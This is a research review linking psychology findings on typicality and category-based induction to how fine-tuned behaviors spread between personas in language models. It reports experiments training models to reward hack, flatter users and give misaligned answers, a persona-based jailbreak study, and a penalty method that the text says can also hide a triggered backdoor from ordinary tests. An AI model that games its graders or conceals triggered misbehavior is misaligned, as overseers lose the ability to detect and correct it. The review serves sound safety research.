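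A category's prototype is its clearest case or its average, and a member's typicality is how close it is to that prototype. To find what makes a member typical, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 20 members from each of six categories, such as furniture and fruit. Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 members of a category. Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by the number of members that had it, and added up the scores of each member's attributes. Members with high totals were mostly the ones that people had rated as typical. Typical members also had less in common with other categories.

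In a later review, *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch (1978) described evidence that people recognize typical members faster, learn them earlier and list them first. But she called the prototype a "convenient grammatical fiction", since the data are judgments of how typical each member is, and she denied that prototypes are a theory of how people represent or learn categories. Similarly, finding that behavior spreads further from typical contexts would not show how it spreads.

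### From robins to other birds

In *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, Rips (1975) ran three experiments with 404 undergraduates to test whether typicality affects inference. One such inference is estimating what proportion of the mice on an island would have a new contagious disease if all the rabbits there had it.

Rips also collected ratings of how similar the species were to each other and to the name of their category, such as "bird". He used multidimensional scaling to turn these ratings into a map, on which a species close to the category name counts as typical. People generalized more from the first species (the premise) to the second (the conclusion) when the two were close on the map and when the premise was typical. The typicality of the conclusion made no detectable difference.

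The argument from robins to penguins should then be stronger than the argument from penguins to robins, even if the distance between them is the same both ways. Rips's explanation is that people who know little about a new property expect it to follow the pattern of familiar ones. Robins share many of their familiar properties with other birds, so people expect them to share a new one too.

In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues described 13 regularities in how people judge such arguments. They chose properties that few people have beliefs about, such as using serotonin as a neurotransmitter, because a property like having a disease might make people think about diet or habitat. People found the argument from robins to all birds stronger than the one from penguins to all birds.

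The asymmetry between two individual species was much less robust. People split evenly when asked to choose between an argument from mice to bats and one from bats to mice, although the mouse is the more typical mammal. Their probability ratings for the two arguments did not differ significantly either. They reliably preferred one argument only when the pair was presented among other pairs and they were told that one argument always gives a better reason, even if only slightly.

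One possible reason is that a typical conclusion also strengthens an inference. In *Properties of inductive reasoning*, Heit (2000) reviewed 25 years of research and knew of no report of such an effect. But the effect is hard to detect, because any species similar to a very typical premise is also close to the center of the category, so similarity and conclusion typicality rise together. Later experiments avoided this problem by using moderately typical premises. They paired each premise with a more typical and a less typical conclusion, and the two kinds of conclusion were equally similar to their premises on average. For example, the premise about vultures was paired with conclusions about sparrows and quails.

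Across 44 such arguments, a more typical conclusion made an argument stronger, but typicality had only about a third of the weight of similarity (standardized coefficients of 0.25 and 0.73). Scores for individual arguments varied a lot. On a ten-point scale, the argument from ducks to canaries scored 4.9 and the one from ducks to ostriches scored 6.8. In transfer terms, premise typicality is a source effect and conclusion typicality a target effect. If typical species have both effects, they partly cancel when the two directions are compared.

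### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues explained their regularities with two quantities. One is the similarity between premise and conclusion. The other is coverage, which is how similar the premise is, on average, to the members of the smallest category that contains both. For an argument from A to B, where K is that category,

strength(A→B) = α · sim(A, B) + (1 − α) · cov(A; K).

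The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between people. Suppose there are only four birds, with these invented similarities:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Eagle | Penguin | Coverage of birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Eagle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Penguin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 |

With α = 0.5, the two directions between robins and penguins are

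- robin to penguin: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.50
- penguin to robin: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40

Every similarity in the table is symmetric, and the difference comes entirely from coverage.

When the conclusion is the whole category, both terms equal the coverage, so the strength is 0.70 from robins to all birds and 0.50 from penguins to all birds. The model also reproduces a common mistake by giving the argument from robins to all birds a higher strength (0.70) than the one from robins to penguins (0.50), although a property of all birds must be a property of penguins.

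When there are several premises, coverage uses each category member's similarity to its closest premise. Robins and sparrows have a coverage of 0.725, barely more than robins alone, while robins and penguins have 0.875. So varied examples support a broad conclusion better than similar ones do. Dymkiewicz and colleagues similarly found that, in fine-tuning, clean examples limited an inoculated behavior better when they came with varied prompts.

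The four birds can stand for contexts, and the strengths for rates of spillover. The average rate in the other three contexts is then 0.65 after training in the robin context and 0.42 after training in the penguin context. This difference doesn't require coverage, since the averages are still 0.60 and 0.33 with α = 1, where only similarity counts. A typical context is by definition similar to many others, so an ordinary symmetric measure of similarity already predicts that behavior trained there will spread widely. Coverage adds the prediction that spillover from a typical context to an atypical one will exceed spillover in the opposite direction.

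Within one category, the model is a symmetric similarity plus a source effect, so the differences around any triangle sum to zero. The sum can be nonzero when the triangle crosses categories. For example, if we add six mammals, including a dog, each with a similarity of 0.1 to every bird, an argument from a bird to the dog depends on coverage of all ten animals, which is 0.34 for robins and 0.26 for penguins. Robins have 0.20 more coverage than penguins among birds but only 0.08 more among all ten animals, so the sum around robin, penguin and dog is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.06.

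Nested categories could thus produce asymmetries that can't arise from a fixed source effect and target effect for each item. But they don't readily explain the asymmetries that Siboni and Rostami measured, because all four triangles made up only of written-answer tasks failed the test. If those tasks form a single category, the model predicts a sum of zero for each triangle. Dividing the tasks into smaller categories might make the model consistent with the result, but that would mean choosing the categories to fit it.

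Personas raise the same problem. The smallest category containing a pirate and a legal adviser could be personas, advisers or people in general, and each choice gives different coverage.

*A Relevance Theory of Induction* describes Steven Sloman's feature-based model, which doesn't use categories, as the other influential account. In its simplest form, an argument's strength is the share of the conclusion's features that the premise also has. In the notation of the contrast model, with source x and target y, this is f(X∩Y)/f(Y). For the default assistant with three features and the pirate mentor with the same three plus two more, the strength is 3/5 = 0.6 from default to pirate and 3/3 = 1 from pirate to default. The Bayesian account predicts the reverse because it divides by the source's features instead.

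### Stored cases instead of a prototype

Coverage compares a premise with every member of the category, without any average member. Some theories of how people sort things into categories work in a similar way. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge a new item only by the individual examples, or exemplars, that it brings to mind. In 1988, Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, applied his generalized version of their model to several experiments. The probability that a person puts item i in category J is

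P(J | i) = (sum of N_j · s_ij over examples j in J) / (sum of N_k · s_ik over all examples k),

where N_j is how often the person saw example j. The similarity s_ij equals e^(−d), as in the simple version of Shepard's law.

An item near the center of a category is moderately similar to all of the category's examples, so it can score well as a member even if the learner has never seen it and doesn't store an average. In an experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, people learned which of two clubs a person belonged to from three attributes, each written here as a digit. Descriptions with more 1s than 2s belonged to Club 1, and those with more 2s belonged to Club 2. Participants never saw 111 during training, but they were more confident that it belonged to Club 1 than they were about 112, which they had seen often. However, they were more confident that they had seen 112 than 111.

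Nosofsky reproduced this pattern using a model with one adjustable number and no prototype, although other psychologists had taken it as a sign that people store a prototype as well as examples. His model puts 111 in Club 1 with probability 0.87 and 112 with probability 0.78, because 112 is one change away from some members of Club 2, while 111 is at least two changes away from all of them. Familiarity, which the model computes as total similarity to all stored examples, is higher for 112 (14.9) than for 111 (5.5).

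Dot patterns gave a similar result. Omohundro showed people three patterns and asked which one they had seen before. They wrongly chose a version shifted toward the category's prototype about twice as often as one shifted the same distance away from the prototype. Omohundro had expected this result if people store a prototype, but Nosofsky's simulations produced it from stored examples alone, because the version shifted toward the prototype is closer to the other examples.

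Prototype and exemplar theories both favor central items, so distinguishing them requires other evidence. People tend to classify and recognize examples they have already seen more accurately than a prototype they haven't, which is hard to explain if they store only an average. But some researchers reported stronger preferences for the prototype than exemplar models seemed able to explain. Zaki and Nosofsky respond in *A high-distortion enhancement effect in the prototype-learning paradigm* that people also learn about the category during the test, which can have large effects.

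The evidence for exemplar models has weaknesses too. Many experiments used only about four examples per category, few enough to memorize. In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar acknowledge that the tests have relied almost entirely on artificial categories, and they use types of rock instead. Nosofsky and Johansen explain several apparent prototype effects by letting similarity change with what people attend to. Their explanation may well be right, but it also makes exemplar models harder to refute.

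For a language model's vectors, the two accounts can be the same thing. The average inner product of a context x with n training examples equals the inner product of x with their mean:

(1/n)(x·e₁ + x·e₂ + … + x·eₙ) = x·ē.

If all the vectors x and e have length 1, ranking contexts by their average cosine with the examples gives the same order as ranking them by their cosine with the examples' mean. Kwon and colleagues used the cosine with a mean hidden state, so their success doesn't favor either account.

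Prototype and exemplar models make different predictions when similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Suppose a developer trains a behavior in two contexts, at −2 and 2 on a line. A prototype model predicts the most spillover at their average, 0. An exemplar model sums the similarity to both training contexts, which gives 2e^(−2) = 0.27 at 0 and 1 + e^(−4) = 1.02 at each training context, so it predicts much less spillover in the middle. Training a language model in two very different contexts and testing it halfway between them would be a fairly direct way to compare these accounts.

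### Properties stated in a prompt

Several groups have given language models the kind of problem that Rips gave people. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) tested early models such as BERT and GPT-2 in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* For 565 items in ten categories, they first measured the probability of the category name after the item, such as "bird" after "A robin is a". These probabilities correlated with Rosch's typicality ratings at only 0.24 to 0.41. A baseline that just counted sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the smaller networks.

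Misra and colleagues then measured the probability of a sentence such as "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax", using invented words so that the models couldn't rely on known facts. Two confounds explained 43% of the variation in the scores. The larger was the models' tendency to repeat the property from the first sentence regardless of the category in the second. After the researchers corrected for this, premises about typical category members still led to higher probabilities, but the effect was modest.

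Later models came closer to human judgments. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on eleven of the regularities that Osherson and colleagues described. In the first of two experiments, 120 people judged which argument was stronger in pairs drawn from a pool of 792 about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-3.5 missed many aspects of human judgment, but GPT-4 showed the same general patterns as people, including the effects of typicality and order, with one exception.

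The exception was non-monotonicity, where an extra premise weakens an argument. People find the argument from flies to bees stronger than the argument from flies and orangutans to bees, because the orangutan suggests that the property isn't specific to insects. GPT-4 dates from early 2023, so its failure here doesn't show whether current models would also fail. Its success may also be slightly overstated, because for most of the regularities Han and colleagues chose the pairs for which the similarity-coverage model predicted the largest differences, and smaller differences might have been harder to reproduce.

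In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked whether models rely on category membership or on similarity. They told four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that a category, such as birds, was "daxable", then asked whether a particular thing was daxable too. Some of these things resembled the category without belonging to it. For example, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82) by one of their measures, and headlights are more similar to vehicles than sleds are by another.

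Between 79% and 90% of the answers were consistent with category membership, depending on the model and the set of questions. The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for similarities based on human judgments and 0.26 to 0.42 for those based on text. Some of this correlation reflects membership itself, since members tend to resemble their category more than outsiders do. But the models were also more likely to answer "yes" for similar members than for dissimilar ones, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the parts of the hidden states responsible for the answers reflected both membership and similarity.

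The premise in these questions was always about a whole category, so the result concerns typical conclusions, not typical premises. Sloman had found the same effect in people, who were more confident that robins share a property of all birds than that penguins do. Category membership also had an effect separate from similarity, which is more useful for understanding spillover. If fine-tuned behavior also spreads more readily within a category of contexts than across its boundary, cosine similarity alone will not capture that difference.

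### Properties learned by fine-tuning

In all these experiments with language models, the new fact was in the prompt and the weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model later answers without the training examples in its prompt. Inference from a prompt therefore isn't evidence of what the same model would learn from training.

Researchers have compared prompting with fine-tuning by giving large pretrained models the same new information, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They designed the information so that the models couldn't have learned it in earlier training. For several kinds of inference, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models can fail even at simple logical deductions and reversals, such as getting from "daxes are larger than wugs" to "wugs are smaller than daxes".

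However, fine-tuning sometimes generalized to reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. The researchers also improved generalization by having a model reason from facts in its prompt, then adding that reasoning to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model some of what it can infer from a prompt, if the training examples state it explicitly.

So GPT-4's humanlike judgments about robins don't show that a model fine-tuned on a fact about robins would apply it to sparrows, let alone more readily than it would apply a fact about penguins. Spillover resembles the human experiments even less, because the goblin training examples that Zhao and colleagues used are answers that mention goblins, not statements that the helpful assistant likes goblins.

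Kim and Choi's result also looks unlike reasoning from a premise, since overlap between activations mattered far more than the attitude their models had learned. That overlap is symmetric, so behavior would spread to a typical context from other contexts as easily as it spread from the typical context to them.

To test whether typicality makes spillover stronger in one direction, researchers would have to train the same behavior equally well in a typical context and an atypical one, then compare the spillover rates in each direction. Among personas, the default persona is an obvious candidate for the typical context.

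## Distance from the default assistant persona

A chat model with no system prompt answers as a helpful assistant, but it can also write as a pirate, a ghost or a secretary. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this default persona among hundreds of others in hidden-state space. Zhao and colleagues later found that fine-tuned behavior tends to spread further when the training prompt is close to the default.

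### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including reviewer, teacher, ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A separate model judged which answers were in character. They then averaged the hidden states of the in-character answers at a middle layer to get a vector for each role. They computed the default assistant's vector from answers to the same questions, given with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

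Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first component was almost the same in all three models, with roles such as evaluator and consultant toward one end and bard, trickster and ghost toward the other. The default persona was 3% of the full range from the evaluator end. On the next nine components, it was 27% to 50% of the range from the nearest end, so it was fairly ordinary in those respects.

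The Assistant Axis is the default's vector minus the average vector of the roles:

a = μ(default) − average of μ(role) over all fully played roles.

This points in much the same direction as the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer.

Steering along the axis changes how readily a model departs from its usual identity. When a system prompt assigned Qwen the role of a debugger and the user asked its name, it answered without steering that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the assistant end made all three models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a persona. For Qwen and Llama, keeping the hidden states from falling below a typical value on the axis cut such answers by nearly 60% without lowering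 scores on capability tests.

The axis measures how far a persona is from the default, but not what kind of persona it is. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn and asked an unrelated harmful question in the next. The second answer was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the default, and the demon gave harmful answers more often.

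### Distance and narrowness in 120 models

Zhao and colleagues explain spillover with the Persona Hierarchy Model. In this model, all contexts share the default persona, which influences behavior even when a prompt brings out a local persona, such as a journalist. Fine-tuning that changes the default persona therefore affects every context, while fine-tuning that changes only the journalist persona affects only the contexts that bring it out.

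Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. Adding a system prompt that told the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%, although the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

To test the idea more widely, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of four behaviors under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about math problems, confirming a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) and reward hacking. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", ordinary jobs such as secretary and merchant, stranger roles such as a homunculus made by alchemy, and a string of random tokens.

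Each prompt's vector is its mean hidden state over 10,000 web texts, computed before fine-tuning. The distance of prompt s from the default is

d(s) = average over layers ℓ of [ 1 − cos( μ_ℓ(s), μ_ℓ(default) ) ],

where the default is the model's usual chat format with no added system prompt. The average covers nine middle layers in each model.

Prompts further from the default gave narrower behavior. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations correspond to roughly half the variation in narrowness for Qwen3-4B and a third for Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the data at random, correlations this high came up less than once in 10,000 shuffles. The paper's abstract says "similarity" instead of "distance", which would reverse the finding, but the measurements are of distance.

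The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may account for part of the result. The strength of the relationship also varied between behaviors. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training contexts, not to estimate how far a behavior will spread.

Zhao and colleagues probably chose their layers more fairly than Kwon and colleagues, who picked the ones with the highest correlations. Zhao and colleagues chose partly by checking which layers of a reward-hacking model affected the trained behavior, which doesn't involve narrowness. Their choice of prompts is more worrying. The published list includes three prompts that ask for one of the trained behaviors, for example by requesting a solution that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. Fine-tuning on reward hacking under that prompt is inoculation prompting, which limits spread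 for reasons that may be unrelated to distance.

All the contexts were fixed system prompts, but a conversation can also move a model away from its default persona. Lu and colleagues found that coding and writing tasks kept models near the assistant end of the axis, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved them away from it. A model fine-tuned on emotional conversations might therefore be some distance from its default persona during training, even with no system prompt. It is unknown whether behavior learned in such conversations spreads less.

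### A symmetric distance and an asymmetric forecast

The cosine between a prompt and the default is the same in both directions, but Zhao and colleagues use it only to describe the source context. That is enough to make the forecast asymmetric. Suppose the expected rate in other contexts, in percent, is

p(i→j) = 60 − 2,000 · d(i).

The default persona is at distance 0, so a behavior trained there should appear 60% of the time elsewhere. A behavior trained in a playful mentor persona, at distance 0.022, should appear 60 − 44 = 16% of the time elsewhere. The forecast for spread from the default to the mentor is therefore 60%, compared with 16% in the other direction.

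This is only a source effect, since j doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The differences around any triangle of contexts therefore sum to zero, so distance from the default can't account for asymmetries that depend on a particular pair, like those in Siboni and Rostami's transfer map. It also predicts the same rate for every target, so a behavior trained in the mentor should reach the legal adviser, the default and the homunculus 16% of the time each.

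The training data may be a better reference point for the targets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the average of the training data in the original model's hidden states. After fine-tuning on harmful data, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance from the training data predicts which cells in a row will be high, whereas distance from the default predicts the row's average.

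Distance from the default may correlate with narrowness only because it picks out unusual prompts, which would be a simpler explanation than a hierarchy of personas. A string of random tokens, for example, is far from the default but presumably also far from most other prompts, so ordinary similarity would also predict narrow behavior there. Comparing distance from the default with each prompt's average distance from all the test prompts would distinguish the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their case for the default rests on their intervention experiments.

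### Replacing hidden states

Activation patching replaces some of a model's hidden states with those from another run or another model. Zhao and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model and its original version the same input, then replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states at one layer with the original's. If the trained behavior becomes less common, the replaced states were contributing to it.

They did this at two places in the input: the system prompt together with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the marker after the user's message that opens the assistant's turn. This second marker is the same text in every context.

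In models where the goblin behavior was narrow, replacing the states at the system prompt greatly reduced it, while replacing those at the assistant marker did little. The reverse was true in the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", where the behavior spread widely. Reward hacking generally spread more widely than goblins, and the assistant marker mattered more for it in most models. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, replacing the marker's states at layer 16 lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46%. Across the models for both behaviors, a larger share of the behavior depended on the system prompt when the behavior was narrower.

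Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant marker carries the influence of the default persona, while the system prompt carries the influence of local personas. The claim about system prompts is not very surprising, since a behavior that appears under one prompt but not others has to depend on the prompt somehow. The claim about the marker is more informative. However, the marker's hidden states can contain information from the system prompt and the question, even though its text is the same in every context. So the result identifies the part of the input that a broad behavior depends on, without showing that the behavior depends on a default persona represented there.

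### Two rounds of fine-tuning

If distance from the default affects how far a behavior spreads, then moving a prompt closer to the default should make behaviors later trained under that prompt spread further. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two ways.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned a model on one behavior with no system prompt, then on the same or a different behavior under another prompt. Averaged over three prompts, the first round reduced the narrowness of the second-round behavior in every combination. When both rounds taught the goblin behavior, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

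Much of that drop is automatic, because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. The separate rates are more revealing:

| Goblin training | Under the second-round prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second round only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both rounds | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the second round of training was run alone, goblins appeared almost entirely under the prompt used in that round. When it followed the first round, the same training raised the goblin rate under other prompts by 21.6 points, so the earlier training changed how the later training spread. The first round may have created a general goblin habit that any further goblin training strengthened, but that can't explain why later training also spread more when the two rounds taught different behaviors. For example, the narrowness of sycophancy fell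 from 20.7 to 7.4 when goblin training came first. Goblin training had also moved the second-round prompts closer to the default. The size of the effect varied between pairs of behaviors.

The second method deliberately changed a prompt's distance from the default. Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's responses to 8,000 web texts with no system prompt, then trained it to give the same responses under a prompt such as the playful mentor. The texts were unrelated to goblins or reward hacking. Then they taught the model a behavior under that prompt as usual. For comparison, they also trained the model to imitate other personas under the playful prompt. The table gives the distance from the default after the first round of training and the narrowness of each behavior after the second.

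| First round | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

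Training to imitate the default persona brought the prompt closest to that persona and gave the lowest narrowness for all three behaviors. The runs for the other personas in the table involved the same kind of extra training, so this is good evidence that the default matters more than they do.

The last row is a control in which neither persona was related to the playful prompt used later. It lowered the narrowness of sycophancy by 9.1 points and raised that of reward hacking by 7.5, so extra training alone can move these numbers substantially. The drop in the narrowness of reward hacking from 18.5 to −0.1 is much larger than either change. The differences between the amnesiac, the angel and the competitor aren't much larger than the control's changes, and they don't follow distance. Of the three, the competitor left the prompt furthest from the default, but the goblin behavior spread most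 broadly with it.

Distance explains the goblin results less well. Imitating the default removed 94% of the distance, but narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. If distance mostly determined spread, goblins should have spread widely from a prompt this close to the default, as they did from "You are a helpful assistant" in Qwen3-4B, where narrowness was 16.6. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues used web texts for both the distance measurement and the imitation training. The two prompts may have become nearly identical on web texts while remaining further apart on the user requests in the goblin data.

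The playful prompt is the opening sentence of the Nerdy instruction that OpenAI used. In this experiment, models trained to mention goblins under that prompt rarely did so under other prompts, although the habit did spread in OpenAI's models. The two results may be compatible, because goblin mentions outside Nerdy rose by a similar proportion to those under it, but not by a similar amount. A small absolute rise would barely show in the rates that Zhao and colleagues measured. The feedback loop in OpenAI's training may also have contributed to the spread.

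### Preserving the default's behavior

If behavior spreads through the default persona, keeping the default unchanged during fine-tuning should contain it. Zhao and colleagues call their method for this persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + E_x KL( f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f_θ(· | default, x) ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training examples under the training prompt. In the second, f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model in training and x is an input. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. The second term therefore penalizes any change in the model's responses when there is no system prompt, but not changes under the training prompt.

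Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, from which behavior usually spreads widely. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. More reward hacking remained in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%. Adding the original model's responses to the training data worked about as well as computing the penalty.

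The penalty applies only under the default, yet the behavior also became rare under prompts that played no part in training, such as a noir detective and a homunculus. The Persona Hierarchy Model predicts this. But the penalty also trains the model to mention goblins in one context and not in another, and a contrast with any second prompt might teach it to rely on the exact wording of the first. Dymkiewicz and colleagues limited an inoculated behavior with clean examples under a variety of prompts, a method that didn't depend on the default having a special role. The experiment lacks a control run that preserves the model's behavior under, say, the journalist prompt and leaves the default free to change. If goblins stayed contained just as well in that run, the default would not be special.

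The helpful-assistant prompt's distance from the default was measured before fine-tuning, so it was the same with and without the penalty. But the prompt's narrowness for goblins was 16.6 points without the penalty and 56.5 with it. Distance can therefore at best predict how far a behavior spreads under ordinary fine-tuning, when nothing in the training data indicates where the behavior should stop.

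The same method strengthens backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger is present. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a trigger as the system prompt, then asked it general questions. With a session number as the trigger and no penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time when the trigger was present and 48.8% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. Someone could use the method to hide bad behavior from ordinary tests as easily as to contain it.

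Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty on Qwen3-4B in the reinforcement learning experiment where inoculation had worked only partly. The grader called a test function that the model could define itself, so an empty test earned full marks. Here the penalty was computed on responses that the model in training writes under the default. It cut cheating from roughly half of the answers to at most 0.2%. Accuracy was 42.7% to 45.1%, about the same as after ordinary training and mostly above the original model's 37.3% to 43.3%. A more common penalty, which discourages change under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but lost most of the accuracy gain.

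This result is useful, but it fits the theory less well than the results on goblins do. Under the theory, the penalty should have confined cheating to the training prompt, but cheating disappeared there too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model trained with rewards has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it, and that the penalty makes this less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, every example shows the model the behavior, so the model doesn't have to discover it.

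### Is the default a prototype?

In the map by Lu and colleagues, the default persona is close to one end of the direction in which personas vary most. This counts against the idea that the default is influential because it is a typical persona, as a robin is a typical bird, at least if typical means central.

Suppose five personas lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the default at 0. The default's average distance from the others is 2.5, and the average for the persona at 2 is 1.5. Coverage in the similarity-coverage model implies that central personas spread behavior most widely, which would make the persona at 2 the best source. The Persona Hierarchy Model instead predicts that the default will be the best source.

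But the center depends on which personas are on the list. Lu and colleagues included many ghosts and tricksters. If all the personas were some kind of assistant, the default would probably be near the middle. The roles most similar to it, such as "generalist", do sound like prototypes of a knowledgeable helper. Zhao and colleagues used both ordinary jobs and fantastic characters. One could average their 15 prompt vectors and check whether distance from that average predicts narrowness better than distance from the default does. If it did, the default would matter only because it is close to the center.

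### Is it a component that personas share?

The Persona Hierarchy Model treats the default persona as a part of every other persona rather than as a central example. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such a part in Gemma-3-4B. They compared the default with four role-played personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

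The role-played personas kept many of the assistant's features. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the default assistant and for all four personas, including the dog. In stories, with one exception, features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. Of the features that Danilov and colleagues selected, the assistant and all four personas shared 24 at layer 9 but only 9 at layer 22.

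The comparison with stories is harder to interpret than the one between the default and the role-played personas, because the story prompts asked for a story, while the default and the personas mostly received the same emotional messages from a user. A feature for comforting the user has little use in a story, whoever narrates it. The result still suggests a way to test whether behavior spreads through a shared assistant component. If it does, mentions of goblins trained into the default persona should also appear when the model plays a janitor, but much less in the speech of characters it writes about.

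How close a persona is to the default also depends on which features one counts. The English teacher was closest to the assistant in style and subject matter, but the features that directly produce assistant-like behavior were strongest in the robot. A single cosine similarity combines both kinds of closeness, and perhaps only one of them affects spillover.

Personas also seem to share part of the mechanism behind their choices, even though their preferences differ. Gilg and colleagues took the direction that predicts the default assistant's preferences in Gemma-3-27B and used it to steer six other personas as they chose between two tasks. Adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the probability of choosing the first from about 5% to 95%, on average. Steering the evil persona with the same direction made its open-ended answers more evil. They found no clear sign of a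 single set of preferences underlying all the personas.

Other traits seem to be shared less across personas. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports extracting vectors for traits such as assertiveness under the default persona and several others. The vector for the same trait differed between personas, and these differences affected how well the vectors worked for steering and detection. If fine-tuning under a pirate prompt strengthens the pirate's version of a trait, it could change the default's version less than it would if the two fully shared a component. A trait vector taken from the default may also fail to detect a behavior that has spread to a distant persona.

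### A shift in all personas at once

Researchers have also looked for a shared component by comparing persona vectors before and after fine-tuning in models with emergent misalignment, using 48 to 200 roles per model family. Every persona vector moved in roughly the same direction, and the average shift accounted for most of the total movement. Steering against that shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama.

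A model that stayed aligned after narrow fine-tuning shifted in the same way, so this is weaker support for a shared component than it looks. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) similarly reports that secure and insecure code moved Qwen2.5 about equally along an axis related to alignment. A common shift therefore seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning. It is compatible with a behavior spreading everywhere, but we can't use it to determine which behavior has spread or how far.

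Within each family, the more misaligned a model was, the further its default persona had moved from the assistant end of the axis compared with a typical role. However, each family had only three to five models, and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful statistical test. The default may also have moved because it was the training context. If the harmful examples had no persona prompt, the model learned from them in its default context, which one would then expect to change most. Fine-tuning on bad advice under a pirate prompt would show whether the default still moves furthest.

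A uniform shift of all personas can't be the whole change. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 73% of GPT-4o's ratings were at either end of the scale, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. In Qwen3-235B, they also measured the effective number of directions along which 1,000 personas vary. Moving every persona by the same amount would leave this number unchanged, but it was 10.5% lower in the final layer of the insecure-code model than in the original.

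Costa and Vicente conclude that the model became worse at keeping characters distinct. Their evidence from hidden states is thin, since the difference between insecure and secure code averaged only about half a percentage point over all layers. The comparison of persona vectors in several families even found that the variation spread over more directions after fine-tuning. But if personas do become less distinct, behavior could spread between them for a reason that no distance measured before fine-tuning would capture.

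### Is it only the most common training context?

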